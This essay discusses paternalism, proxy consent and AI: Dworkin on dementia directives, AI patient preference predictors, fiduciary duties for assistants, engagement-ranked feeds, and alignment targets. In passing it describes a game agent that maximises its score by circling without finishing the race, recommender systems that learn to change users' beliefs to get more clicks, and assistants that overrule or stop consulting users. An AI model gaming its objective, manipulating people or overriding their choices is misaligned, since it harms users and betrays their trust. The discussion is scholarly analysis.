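Gerald Dworkin's *Consent, representation, and proxy consent* (1988) discusses who may decide for people who can't decide for themselves, and what criteria the proxy should use. The chapter is mainly about parents and the use of children in medical treatment and research. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* describes the two criteria the law has developed. Substituted judgement means deciding as the patient would have decided if she were able to. Under the best interests standard, the proxy does what would be good for her, which has usually meant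 what nearly any reasonable person would want, such as comfort, freedom from pain and the recovery of lost abilities.

Suppose the motorcyclist crashes and is unconscious. The surgeons can amputate her foot or try to rebuild it, which carries a higher risk of a fatal infection. Most reasonable people might prefer the amputation. But her brother knows she would take a considerable risk to keep riding, so substituted judgement may favour rebuilding the foot.

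The orthodox view puts the standards in order:

1. If the patient left written instructions, called an advance directive, follow them.
2. If she didn't, work out what she would have chosen from her past decisions and values.
3. If nobody knows enough about those, or she has never been able to make such decisions, do what is best for her.

Substituted judgement doesn't apply to a young child, because she has never been able to make the kind of decision a proxy would have to reconstruct. But if she loves dancing, a proxy who ignored that when choosing between treatments would be judging her interests badly. According to the encyclopedia, on any reasonable theory of welfare, much of a person's good consists in getting what she values. The child's view still isn't decisive, because she may not realise that something she values would destroy everything else she cares about.

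Ronald Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, also attacks the orthodox view. He mentions a family who persuaded a judge to end a man's treatment by arguing that he had been vigorous and loved physical activity, so he would not have wanted to live without it. Dworkin accepts that such reasoning can help show what is best for a patient, but he denies that acting on it respects the patient's autonomy, because the man never made the decision. Autonomy lets people shape their own lives, but it doesn't entitle others to make choices for them just because those choices fit how they have lived.

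A person's preferences are distinct from her decisions. If a patient is unconscious, a guess about what she would say may be the best guide anyone has, but it isn't her decision.

Dworkin's view can require a proxy to go against what the person would have chosen, though. Suppose a woman has spent her life giving scarce things to people who needed them more, and would certainly have refused an expensive treatment so that someone else could have it. The treatment would be good for her. If her known values count only as evidence of her interests, her proxy should accept it on her behalf. Many people would think that he had let her down.

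### Margo

Dworkin thinks that an actual past decision can bind other people, even when the patient no longer remembers it. In *Life's Dominion*, he discusses Margo, who has Alzheimer's disease. Byers (2020), in *Eudaimonia and well-being*, describes her as very sociable, clearly enjoying her life and expressing no wish to die. Suppose that years ago, when she was fully competent, Margo signed a directive refusing life-saving treatment if she ever developed dementia, and that she now has pneumonia, which antibiotics would probably cure.

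Dworkin thinks Margo's doctors should withhold the antibiotics. In the 1986 essay, he considers two reasons for respecting people's decisions. On the "evidentiary" view, which resembles Mill's argument from knowledge, Margo's directive would carry little weight, since people are poor judges of circumstances they have never been in. Dworkin prefers the "integrity" view, on which autonomy lets people shape their lives around their own character and convictions. Someone who cares about her life as a whole will care how it ends, so she needs the power to decide that in advance.

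Dworkin tests this with a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a document telling his doctors to refuse him a blood transfusion even if he begs for one. If he is competent when he begs, his plea prevails because it is a new decision that replaces the old one. But if an accident has left him temporarily deranged, and he will be appalled by the transfusion when he recovers, Dworkin thinks that giving it would violate his autonomy, even though he is demanding it. On this view, the earlier decision stands unless the person changed their mind while still competent, and Margo never did.

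The Witness will recover and have to live with what the doctors did, but Margo won't, which weakens the comparison between them. Dworkin replies that future regret can't be what matters, since we would give blood to a competent man who begged for it even if we knew he would regret it tomorrow. But this shows only that expected regret isn't enough to override a competent plea, and it could still be part of our reason for overriding a deranged one.

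Dworkin admits that his view has "austere consequences", because it applies even to a patient who pleads to live. He accepts that we might find it inhumane to refuse the plea, but thinks that granting it would violate the patient's autonomy.

He also argues that following the directive is good for Margo, because it serves her critical interests. Other people can satisfy such interests when the person no longer has them in mind, as they might preserve a beautiful wooden boat for the sailor who loved it. This is hard to reconcile with his claim that nothing improves a life unless the person endorses it, since Margo now sees no value in dying. He can reply that she endorsed this ending when she was able to judge it. Byers reports that Jennifer Hawkins denies that an ending could be good for Margo for that reason, because Hawkins holds that nothing is good for a person unless it improves her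 experience or she values it at the time.

Rebecca Dresser argues in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that doctors should sometimes disregard a directive to hasten death if the patient can still enjoy and take part in her life. One of her reasons is that people can't know beforehand how they will value life with dementia. People make other large decisions in similar ignorance, such as having a child, but parents can revise their plans as they learn what parenthood is like. The patient with dementia can't revise her directive, because on Dworkin's view nothing she says now counts.

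Agnieszka Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency*, gives a more direct answer, using Dworkin's own standard. She disputes his claims that patients like Margo have lost the capacity for autonomy and can no longer form critical interests. Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines the ability to have genuine values with the ability to act on them. A woman in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease may still care deeply about her family and about helping others, but be too confused to work out how to act on those values. Jaworska thinks that having these values gives the woman authority, and that her proxy's job is to help her live by them.

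Jaworska's reply seems right for patients who still value things, and it exposes a problem in Dworkin's test. He suggests that a patient may have lost the capacity for autonomy if her choices are radically discontinuous with her earlier values. But when a healthy woman of forty becomes a nun after years of mocking religion, we don't conclude that she can't run her life. Treating discontinuity as a sign of incapacity in Margo already assumes that her earlier values should prevail. Jaworska's reply helps less with a patient who has only pleasures left, such as warmth and music. In that case, the dispute is again about whether the directive still serves the patient's interests, or whether she is even the same person. Rakowski, in *The Sanctity of Human Life*, doubts that Dworkin has shown she is. He argues that if severe dementia breaks the links of memory and purpose, the directive looks like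 one person's instructions about the care of another.

### Predicting a patient's wishes

Most patients, unlike Margo, never signed a directive. *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* adds that directives often don't cover the situation that arises. Relatives then have to guess what the patient would want, often in a hurry and in great distress, and they often guess wrong.

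In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a statistical tool that would predict a patient's wishes from surveys of people with similar characteristics, such as age, sex and religion. Critics objected that deciding for a patient based on what similar people want doesn't respect her as an individual. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) suggests using the patient's own words instead. The proposed tool, usually abbreviated to P4, would be a language model trained first on a huge quantity of general text and then on her emails, posts and other records. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2026) reports that P4's proposers are still working on a full prototype.

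*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025), the closest test so far, used answers from 1,811 Swiss participants in a survey of older people to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart and breathing stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information likely to be in medical records, and a third added more about the person's preferences. All three did better than the participants' own partners, and the highest accuracy was 70.6 percent.

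How impressive this result is depends on how varied the answers were. If, hypothetically, 65 percent of participants wanted resuscitation, always guessing "yes" would be right 65 percent of the time. Outperforming the partners is more informative, since doctors would normally ask them.

In *Can Large Language Models Predict Patient Treatment Choices?*, Cheng, Gonzalez and colleagues got a similar result with GPT-4, a language model. They generated 50 synthetic patients from the real answers of people with a history of cancer. Each patient made 48 choices between two treatments that differed in expected survival, side effects on health, and cost. After seeing 28 of a patient's choices, GPT-4 predicted the other 20 with about 70 percent accuracy. With only five examples, its accuracy was 53 percent, barely better than chance. The examples were neater and more closely related to the choices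 being predicted than most people's emails would be.

Both tests compare predictions with what people say, or are simulated as saying, in a hypothetical situation. Nobody can check a prediction against the wishes of a patient who can't express any, and a patient who recovers may have changed her mind. Earp and colleagues answer that relatives' guesses have the same problem, so we should compare the methods on competent people and use whichever does better. *Artificial intelligence and medical futility* cites a review in which about 30 percent of patients changed their end-of-life preferences unpredictably, which limits how accurate any predictor, human or machine, can be.

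Marchegiani (2026), in *P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary*, presents the main objection to P4s as a dilemma. If the patient's records show what she wanted, her family and doctors should read them. If they don't, the model will fill the gap with patterns from its general training, so its prediction will again be based on what other people want. Worse, it may write in her style, leading a distressed family to think they are hearing from her. Training also removes context. A message saying "just shoot me if I end up like that" could be a joke, a remark after a bad day, or a settled conviction, but the model would learn only from the words. Marchegiani instead proposes a search tool that would find relevant statements and show them word for word, with their dates and sources.

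The dilemma is a little too simple, because records can contain a lot of weak evidence. Hundreds of a woman's emails, read together, might suggest that she dreaded depending on others, even if no single email shows what she would want. A model might detect such a pattern better than a tired relative reading extracts. But the search tool might find an actual decision, such as a letter in which she explains exactly what she wants if she has a stroke. A predictor, however accurate, can only estimate what she would have decided, and on Ronald Dworkin's view that estimate is evidence about her good, not an exercise of her autonomy. Weissglass, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *AI preference prediction beyond substituted judgement*, argue for using predictors in best interests decisions as well, which avoids treating the prediction as her own decision.

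It may be better to use the technology while a person is still competent. Earp and colleagues mention a suggestion that a P4 could draft an advance directive for her to correct and approve. This would save her some work and leave the decision to her.

### AI assistants as fiduciaries

A predictor helps with what to choose, but the person relying on an agent also needs to know whose interests it serves. The law addresses this problem with human professionals through fiduciary duty. A fiduciary, such as a lawyer or trustee, acts for someone who depends on their judgement and can't easily check it, and must therefore be loyal to that person's interests. Erickson (2026), in *Who Does Your AI Work For?*, argues for holding conversational AI to the same standard, which current law does not. For example, an assistant that recommended small-business loans would have to disclose it if payday lenders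 funded the company behind it. An assistant also couldn't keep a user talking at the expense of their mental health.

Lange (2026), in *AI Alignment and Fiduciary Obligation*, places the duties on developers, because they control how an assistant behaves and can change it after users have come to rely on it. He lists four:

- Loyalty forbids a developer to put its own interest, for instance in keeping users engaged, ahead of theirs.
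- Care requires it to find out about harms that users can't see for themselves, such as a slow slide into delusion over months of conversation.
- Candour requires it to tell users about important changes.
- Good faith limits the grounds on which it may make those changes.

A developer can breach these duties without harming anyone, just as a trustee does when she invests the trust's money in her own business and happens to make a profit.

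Lange imagines a developer that acts paternalistically in good faith. It makes its assistant resist users' requests more often because it believes this is better for them. It expects to lose business and announces the change in advance, so it is neither disloyal nor secretive. Lange thinks the developer exceeds its authority even if it is right about what is good for its users, because people who signed up to use an assistant did not agree to the developer's view of how they should live. He would require special justification for such a change and, where possible, settings that let users choose.

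When a request harms only the person making it, Erickson would have a fiduciary assistant refuse advice on self-harm but answer someone who asks about the best vape, perhaps with a warning about the risks. He suggests drawing the line by considering how severe and likely the harm is, whether it is immediate or gradual, and whether it affects anyone else. On this approach, the assistant would help the motorcyclist hire a motorcycle and perhaps mention the risk of head injuries.

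Erickson bases the refusals on the client's best interests, which again raises the question of whose standard of welfare to use. Loyalty forbids an agent to sacrifice the client's interests to its own, but it doesn't settle that question, because a friend can be loyal whether they overrule you or do as you ask. In human practice, the client often makes the decision. A lawyer who thinks her client should accept a settlement has to say so, but the client can still reject it.

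Lange's account restricts the developer more, but only once people are using the product. He gives developers wide latitude in the original design, so a developer would not breach good faith by selling an assistant that refused to discuss vaping from the first day, because its users would have signed up for that kind of assistant. The developer's duty of care, to watch for harms users don't notice, can also conflict with its duty of good faith, not to impose its view of their good. If a man talks to a companion app for six hours a day, he may have lost sight of what it is doing to him, or he may simply like it. Lange acknowledges that distinguishing impaired self-observation from a correct preference is itself a judgement about the user, and he proposes that independent reviewers check it rather than leaving the developer the final word. This is again the problem of distinguishing soft from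 hard paternalism, and calling the developer a fiduciary doesn't make it easier.

### What delegation covers

Under Gerald Dworkin's definition, an act is paternalistic only if the person doesn't consent to it, and delegation is a form of consent. If the motorcyclist tells her assistant to book whatever holiday would be best for her, and it books a week's walking because walking is safer, she may be disappointed. But the assistant hasn't treated her paternalistically, because she asked it to judge what would be good for her.

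She asked for a motorcycle, so her request doesn't cover hiring a car because cars are safer. She let the assistant choose the company and model, and arguably decide about the helmet, but not decide whether she should ride. If the assistant hires the car, it interferes with her plans, without her consent, for her own good, which meets all three of Dworkin's conditions for paternalism. If it had chosen the car because the company's owner earned a commission, that would have been disloyal but not paternalistic.

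People rarely say how much authority they are handing over, so an agent has to ask what they would have thought they were agreeing to. Wanting a result isn't enough to count as agreement, as with Ernest and his debts, and neither is habit. The woman who has followed an engine's advice for ten years accepted each recommendation when it came. If the engine starts buying things without asking, because she always says yes, it is treating her past decisions as permission to stop consulting her.

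She can also take back a choice she has delegated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Informed Consent* notes that a substantial medical intervention is normally impermissible once a capable adult changes her mind about it, even if she has agreed to it repeatedly and it would help her. The exception is an advance arrangement like Odysseus's, and the motorcyclist made none. If she sees the helmet on the booking and asks the assistant to remove it, the assistant can mention the risk, but she has taken back whatever authority it had to decide about helmets.

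## Recommender systems and the gap between clicks and considered wishes

The motorcyclist told her assistant what she wanted, though she forgot to mention the helmet. When she opens a video app in the evening, she usually gives no instruction, so the recommender system has to choose videos based on her past behavior.

### How engagement ranking works

Most large feeds run on a loop:

1. The system logs what each user does, such as what she clicks, shares or replies to, and how long she watches.
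2. A statistical model uses these records to predict how she would respond to each item she might see next.
3. The system combines the predictions into a score and puts the highest-scoring items at the top.
4. It logs her response to those items, and the new records help to train the model.

All this behaviour is generally called engagement. Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2023) report in *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* that Twitter's ranking in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement, including replying to a tweet and staying on one for at least two minutes. The ranking matters because people see only a fraction of what is available. Mills and Sætra (2022), in *The autonomous choice architect*, cite a 2015 estimate that Facebook showed each user about 300 of a possible 1,500 posts a day. They count this selection as a nudge because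 users can still visit any page themselves.

Platforms have a commercial reason to rank by engagement, because most of their revenue comes from advertising (ProMarket, *How Toxic Content Drives User Engagement on Social Media*, 2025). But a platform that cared only about its users might do the same, on the theory that people watch what they want to watch. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) compares such a platform to a party host who refills a bowl of potato chips after a guest empties it. The guest may love the chips, or may be hoping that the host will take the bowl away. The host can't tell which from the empty bowl, and a platform that treats clicks as preferences is likewise assuming that people want what they click on.

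Suppose the app can show the motorcyclist two videos. She would watch Item A, a compilation of motorcycle crashes, for ten minutes but rate it 2 out of 10 the next morning. She would watch Item B, about adjusting a drive chain, for four minutes and rate it 6.

| | Minutes watched | Later rating | Place by minutes | Place by rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Item A | 10 | 2 | 1st | 2nd |
| Item B | 4 | 6 | 2nd | 1st |

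A platform could combine the two measures by multiplying the rating by some weight *w* and adding the minutes. A then scores 10 + 2*w* and B scores 4 + 6*w*, so B comes first if *w* is more than 1.5. But data about what she watches can't show how many minutes a point of her rating is worth, so somebody has to choose *w*.

Ranking by ratings also assumes that people judge a video better the next morning than while they are watching it. This is often plausible, but a viewer may have enjoyed a video of crashes and given it a low rating because she was embarrassed about enjoying it.

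### Two selves sharing one user

Kleinberg and colleagues built a mathematical model of a platform that wants only to benefit its users but can observe only their behaviour. Each user has an impulsive self and a reflective self, and the model takes the reflective self's preferences to be the user's real ones. It has four quantities:

- *v* is the average value of an item to the reflective self while she is still interested.
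- *W* is the value of whatever else she could be doing in the time an item takes.
- *q* is the chance, after each item, that the reflective self still wants more. Kleinberg and colleagues call this "span".
- *p* is the chance that an item appeals to the impulsive self, so that she moves on to the next one without considering whether to stop. They call this "moreishness".

A session has two phases. The first lasts until the reflective self has had enough, which takes 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, each with a net value of *v* − *W*. In the second phase she would rather leave, but she carries on for as long as the items keep appealing to her impulsive self. This adds *p*/(1 − *p*) items on average, which are worth nothing to her and cost her *W* each. Her expected net value *S* is therefore

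$$E[S] = \max\left(\frac{v - W}{1 - q} - \frac{pW}{1 - p},\ 0\right)$$

and, if she uses the platform at all, the expected length of her session *T* is

$$E[T] = \frac{1}{1 - q} + \frac{p}{1 - p}$$

The maximum with zero is there because the reflective self can anticipate all this. If a visit would leave her worse off on average, she doesn't open the app, and *T* is zero.

Suppose *v* is 3, *W* is 1 and *q* is 0.8. The first phase then lasts five items and is worth 10 units to her. The table shows what happens as the platform increases only the moreishness of its content.

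| Moreishness (*p*) | Items viewed | Net value to her |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 6 | 9 |
| 0.8 | 9 | 6 |
| 0.9 | 14 | 1 |
| 0.92 | 0 | 0 |

The platform can see only the middle column, where the numbers improve steadily until, at 0.92, a visit would leave her worse off and she quits altogether. If the platform had instead kept *p* at zero and offered content that stayed interesting for longer, she might also have viewed nine items, but they would have been worth 18 units to her instead of 6, a difference that can't be detected from session length alone.

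By the main theorem, if the content that keeps her longest is strictly worse for her than the content that is best for her, then either it is more moreish, or it has a longer span and a lower value per item. The second possibility doesn't involve the impulsive self. Kleinberg and colleagues give the example of a long series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. If ten such videos are worth 1.5 each, she gains 5 units after subtracting the value of her time, whereas she would have gained 10 from five videos worth 3 each.

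But moreish content isn't always worse for her. If raising *p* from 0 to 0.5 also raised the value of each item from 3 to 3.5, her net value would go up from 10 to 11.5. Engagement is also a reasonable guide when no content is very moreish and all of it is about equally valuable. If *p* is never above 0.1, every option's average value is within 0.1 of 3, and the best session for her is five items long, she loses at most about 1.3 units when a platform maximises engagement.

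All of this identifies the user with her reflective self, which Kleinberg and colleagues assume without argument. Someone who means to read about pensions but spends the evening enjoying funny videos may, like Ted the smoker, care no more about his higher-order preference than about the one he acts on. Whatever the right standard is, though, a platform that observes only how long people stay can't assume that it is meeting that standard.

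### The Twitter audit

The model doesn't measure how far engagement and considered wishes diverge in practice. Milli and colleagues studied this with 806 American Twitter users in February 2023. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets that Twitter's engagement ranking would have shown each person. At the same time, the researchers used Twitter's data service to request the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then read all the tweets in random order and said whether they wanted to see tweets like each one.

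Overall, readers slightly preferred the tweets that the engagement ranking picked, by 0.06 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how much answers typically vary). But they liked its political tweets less than those in the chronological feed, by 0.18 standard deviations. The tweets it picked also expressed more anger, by 0.47 standard deviations overall and 0.75 among political tweets. They were more hostile to the reader's political opponents or allies, and left readers feeling worse about their opponents.

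These numbers don't support the common complaint that engagement ranking gives people a feed they hate. Someone who mostly follows cooks and footballers may have been a little better off with engagement ranking. Milli and colleagues found a divergence mainly in political tweets. Twitter's own experiments had shown that people spent more time on the site with engagement ranking, so time spent was a poor guide to which political tweets they wanted.

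Milli and colleagues also tried ranking by what people said they wanted. They scored each of a person's roughly twenty tweets 1 for "yes", 0 for "indifferent" and −1 for "no", and kept the top ten. The resulting feeds were less angry and less partisan, almost entirely because they contained fewer tweets from the other political side and fewer attacks on the reader's own side. Attacks on the other side were about as common as before. So when people get the political feed they ask for, they hear less from those who disagree with them. Anyone who thinks this is bad for them, or for democracy, has to appeal to some standard other than their stated wishes. Breaking ties in favour of less hostile tweets greatly reduced the hostility without showing people more from their own side.

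The audit has several limits:

- The new ranking had only about twenty tweets to choose from, and the engagement ranking had picked half of them. Polite tweets from the other side may have been scarce.
- The participants were younger than Twitter users in a national survey (53 percent were under 35, compared with 33 percent) and more of them were Democrats.
- Judging twenty tweets one at a time is not much like scrolling, and some people may have got tired of it.
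- Over time the engagement ranking influences whom people follow, so it also affects the chronological feed that the audit used as a baseline.

### Later experiments with other rankings

The audit describes Twitter's ranking as it was in February 2023, five months before the platform was renamed X, and X can change the ranking at any time without telling researchers. Later experiments are better evidence of what happens when someone deliberately changes a feed.

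*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024) describes a ten-day experiment in the summer of 2024 in which 1,256 X users installed an extension that reordered their feeds. The extension moved posts expressing partisan animosity or antidemocratic attitudes further down some users' feeds and added more of them to others'. People who saw fewer of these posts felt about 2 degrees warmer towards the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100, and those who saw more felt about 2.5 degrees colder. People who saw fewer also reported less anger and sadness while scrolling, although this effect had faded by the survey afterwards. Their use of X did not change significantly.

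*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports a larger test on Facebook, Reddit and X around the 2024 American election. The researchers assigned 9,386 people to either the platforms' usual rankings or one of five alternatives for up to six months. One alternative replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both average Republicans and average Democrats to find valuable. Another added news from 95 credible outlets. Taken together, the alternatives reduced hostility between the parties by about 0.03 standard deviations. People given the alternatives spent 0.37 fewer minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 fewer on Reddit, but 0.32 more on X. They also reported slightly fewer positive experiences, and their well-being didn't change.

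These effects are very small, though Stray and colleagues expect they would be larger if the platforms made the changes themselves, partly because people would then have less reason to write divisive posts. The results on usage may matter more than those on hostility. If a different ranking reduces each user's daily time on Facebook by 22 seconds and increases it on X by 19, it is hard for platforms to argue that they can't afford to rank by anything but engagement. But researchers chose these rankings to benefit society, so we can learn little from them about whether people would be happier with feeds based on their own considered wishes.

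### When the ranking changes the user

So far the motorcyclist's wishes have stayed the same while the system tried to discover them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, consider systems whose actions change what people want. In their main example, Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but if the system shows him some anyway, he becomes a believer and wants more. He would rate the first exposure at −100, but as a believer he rates each later one at +100. A system that maximises the sum of the ratings Bob gives at each step will therefore convert him if it has at least three steps, because −100 + 100 + 100 = +100.

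A recommender system can have an incentive to persuade Bob even if nobody programs it to. Carroll and colleagues argue that this happens when engineers train the system, by trial and error, to get as many clicks as possible over a long period, because changing a user's tastes can be a good way to get more clicks. Training the system to maximize only the next click would protect Bob, since his first exposure loses clicks. But it would also encourage clickbait, which gets immediate clicks but loses the user's trust over time.

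It might seem better to pick the right version of Bob and serve him. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of doing this and find a problem with each:

| Whose ratings the system maximises | What can go wrong |
|---|---|
| Bob's at each moment | Converting him pays off |
| Bob's at the end | His earlier objections count for nothing |
| Bob's at the start | If he starts as a believer, the system keeps him one |
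| Those Bob would have had without the system | It can't help him to improve on them |
| Bob's at each moment, with no influence allowed | It may be able to do almost nothing |
| Bob's at the next step only | Clickbait |
| Those of one version of Bob, chosen as correct | Somebody has to choose |
| Any, provided no version of Bob ends up worse off than without the system | Often only doing nothing qualifies |

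Serving the preferences Bob had when he first signed up can go badly wrong, even though it looks the most respectful. Carroll and colleagues describe Derek, whose greatest ambition is to be a poet but who would hate the life once he had it. A system faithful to that ambition would push him into poetry and keep him there, however miserable he was.

No choice between the earlier and the later preferences is neutral. Bob's example could have the same numbers with jazz in place of the conspiracy theories. Bob can't stand jazz, but a few weeks of listening would make him love it. He would again rate the first exposure at −100 and the later ones at +100, yet many people would say that a friend who got him listening had done him a favour. The two cases differ in whether the change is an improvement, or perhaps in how it came about, and the ratings don't show either. Leaving Bob alone isn't neutral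 either, because it favours the tastes he already has from his upbringing, his friends and other companies' advertising.

Gerald Dworkin's requirement of procedural independence lets us judge such changes by whether anyone deceived Bob or bypassed his ability to reflect, without first ranking jazz above conspiracy theories. A feed that showed him fabricated evidence would fail this test. The test is less helpful with a feed that shows him one kind of true story far more often than any other, because the selection is neither a lie nor an argument, and Bob may never notice it.

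Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) found evidence in *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* that a feed can change people in lasting ways. In the summer of 2023, they randomly assigned 4,965 American users of X to its algorithmic or chronological feed for about seven weeks. Among people who had previously used the chronological feed, those who switched to the algorithmic one moved towards conservative positions. For example, they were 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritise issues that Republicans consider important, such as immigration and crime. They were also more likely to follow conservative activists. Their party loyalties and hostility to the other party didn't change.

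Switching the algorithm off had no comparable effect on people who had been using it. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that this is because people keep following the accounts the algorithm introduced them to. Among people who started on the chronological feed, those assigned to the algorithm ended up with chronological feeds that had 60 percent more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of those who never switched. The explanation is plausible but not certain, because people who had chosen the chronological feed themselves may react differently from everyone else. The experiment also doesn't show that X's system promoted these posts *because* they would change people, which is the incentive that worries Carroll and colleagues. But the users' opinions and the accounts they chose to follow did change, and a system that later learned from those choices would be learning partly from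 its own effects.

### Whether ranking by considered wishes is paternalistic

If the app ranked videos by ratings instead of viewing time, the motorcyclist would see fewer crash videos. Under Gerald Dworkin's conditions, this isn't paternalism as long as she can still find them by searching. Something has to come first in the feed, and she isn't entitled to have it be whatever she would watch longest. If the ratings are her own and she knows what the app uses them for, she has also consented.

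It would be different if the app, for her own good, hid the crash videos from her searches or ignored a "rank by what I watch" setting she had chosen. Her ratings are evidence of what she prefers, but choosing the setting is a decision about her own feed.

Most people rarely rate anything, so a platform would usually have to predict their considered wishes, and it could easily apply someone else's standard instead. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (Kim, Buntain and Ciampaglia, 2026) studied 20 Americans aged 18 to 24 who said they wanted high-quality news but often engaged with low-quality posts. It measured quality by the ratings that the company NewsGuard gives to news sources. A user who says he wants high-quality news may not mean news from sources that NewsGuard rates highly. If a platform promoted those sources in his feed for his own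 good, it would be relying on NewsGuard's judgement while claiming to follow the user's own.

Kim and colleagues also asked participants to put together an ideal feed for an imaginary person rather than for themselves, to stop them from giving answers that made them look good. These feeds were higher in quality than one designed for engagement, and participants found them more satisfying. Still, people may be more willing to prescribe accurate and varied news for somebody else than to read it themselves. The study also can't show how common the gap is, because the researchers left out people who didn't have one.

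The rankings that Stray and colleagues tested aren't paternalistic in Dworkin's sense, because their main purpose was to reduce hostility between groups, not to benefit the person scrolling. The participants had also agreed to take part. A platform that used the same rankings on everyone without telling them would still not be paternalistic, but users could object that it was secretly trying to change their political feelings. They might never find out, since 74 percent of the participants in Piccardi and colleagues' experiment noticed no effect on their experience of X.

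### Asking, controls and the European rules

The most obvious way to learn people's considered wishes is to ask them, and platforms already run surveys. But nobody can rate everything she sees, and her answers about one post may not apply to the next. Kleinberg and colleagues therefore suggest using surveys to find out when engagement is misleading. If changes that lengthen sessions also make people less satisfied with them, the platform should rely less on session length. To help measure moreishness, it could also ask people how long they *want* to spend and compare this with how long they stay. It shouldn't aim only to minimise regretted time, because that time would be lowest if nobody used the platform.

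Researchers have also tried asking about people's values in general. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) describes a method that reorders posts from a person's X feed using weights from a questionnaire about their values. This requires far fewer answers than rating individual posts, but it doesn't show how much of each value someone who values both tradition and excitement wants in her feed at a particular time.

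In *Social Media Feed Elicitation* (2026), participants preferred a feed built from an interview to a baseline feed 48 percent of the time, and preferred the baseline 29 percent of the time. Other participants, who specified what they wanted manually in a structured format, preferred their own feed 33 percent of the time and the baseline 28 percent, a difference that could easily be due to chance. This suggests that people find it easier to explain what they want than to configure it, although no participants compared the two kinds of feed directly.

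These figures don't capture one advantage of controls, which is that the motorcyclist decides part of the ranking herself when she moves a slider, whereas the platform decides what to do with her survey answers. Researchers have tested sliders for topics, filters for rudeness, and menus that let people choose between algorithms. Some platforms also let users add reminders to take a break, which in Kleinberg and colleagues' model help most when the rest of the feed is very moreish. But Kim and colleagues report that people often struggle to use controls and don't understand how their actions affect the feed. Many people never use them, and in Gauthier and colleagues' sample, 76 percent were on the algorithmic feed, which was X's default.

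The European Union's Digital Services Act, adopted in 2022, requires online platforms to explain the main parameters of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions. If a platform offers several ways of ranking, it must let users switch between them at any time, directly from the feed. Platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU must also offer at least one option that isn't based on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone or predict things about them, such as their preferences. A chronological feed of the accounts a person follows is one way to comply.

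This gives people a right to refuse engagement ranking without explaining themselves or proving that their reasons are good. It doesn't give them a right to a better feed. A feed that used the motorcyclist's ratings to predict what she would value on reflection would normally count as profiling too, so a platform can comply without ever offering her one. The Act also doesn't require the unprofiled option to be the default. If Gauthier and colleagues are right about why switching the algorithm off did so little, the accounts followed by someone who has used it for years will still reflect its influence. She may need help reviewing those accounts as well as a button to change the order of her feed.

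The three remedies work better together than separately. A platform could interview the motorcyclist, turn her answers into settings she can read, and let her correct them before they take effect. The settings would then be her decision rather than the platform's guess, much as a patient might correct and approve a computer-drafted advance directive. She might approve a feed without crash videos on Sunday and then search for them on Tuesday. The platform should show her the videos she searched for and leave her feed as she set it, unless she has asked it in advance to refuse, as Odysseus asked his men.

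## What an AI assistant should do when a request seems bad for the user

A recommender system has to infer what people want, whereas an assistant often gets a clear instruction and may still have reason to doubt it. Suppose Hannah has told her AI assistant that she is saving for a house deposit. She needs £30,000, has £24,000 and saves £500 a month, so she should get there in a year. She then tells the assistant to book two weeks in Sicily for £4,000 and pay for it out of her savings, which would delay the house by eight months.

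### Six things an assistant might follow

Researchers call an AI system "aligned" when it reliably acts in line with people's wishes or values, but a person's wishes and values can point in different directions. The philosopher Iason Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values and Alignment*, distinguishes six things a system might follow. They give Hannah's assistant different guidance:

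| What the assistant follows | What it does with her request |
|---|---|
| Instructions: what she literally says | Books the holiday |
| Expressed intentions: what she means | Books it, unless she also means to buy the house next summer |
| Revealed preferences: what her behaviour suggests | Depends on how it interprets her past choices |
| Informed preferences: what she would want if rational and informed | Books it if she would still go after seeing the delay |
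| Interests: what is objectively best for her | Depends on how the holiday compares with an earlier house |
| Values: what it morally ought to do, as she or society defines this | Depends on the principles (Mill's would have it book) |

Hardly anyone wants an assistant to be completely literal. Gabriel mentions an artificial agent that learned to maximise its score in a boat-racing game by going round in circles without finishing the race. A literal assistant might put Hannah on a flight with two overnight stops because she hadn't ruled that out. Following her intentions avoids this, but intentions can be misinformed or conflict with each other. Hannah intends to go to Sicily and to buy a house next summer, and she may not have noticed that she can't afford both.

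Her past behaviour is harder to interpret than it looks. Tan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, describe a common way of inferring preferences, which assumes that the probability of a person choosing option *c* follows this rule:

$$P(c) \propto \exp(\beta\, E[U(c)])$$

Here *E*[*U*(*c*)] is the expected utility of the option to her, and *β* measures how reliably she picks what she prefers, with zero meaning that she chooses at random. Suppose Hannah has taken an expensive holiday in three of the last four years and saved the money in the other. The odds are 3 to 1, so *β* times the difference in utility must be the natural logarithm of 3, about 1.1. If *β* is 1, holidays are worth 1.1 units more to her than saving. But if *β* is −1, saving is worth 1.1 units more, and she tends to pick what she likes less. It would be strange for her to choose everything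 that way, but someone with a weakness for holidays might describe herself in roughly those terms. The assistant has to assume something about how rational she is, because it can't work that out from her choices alone.

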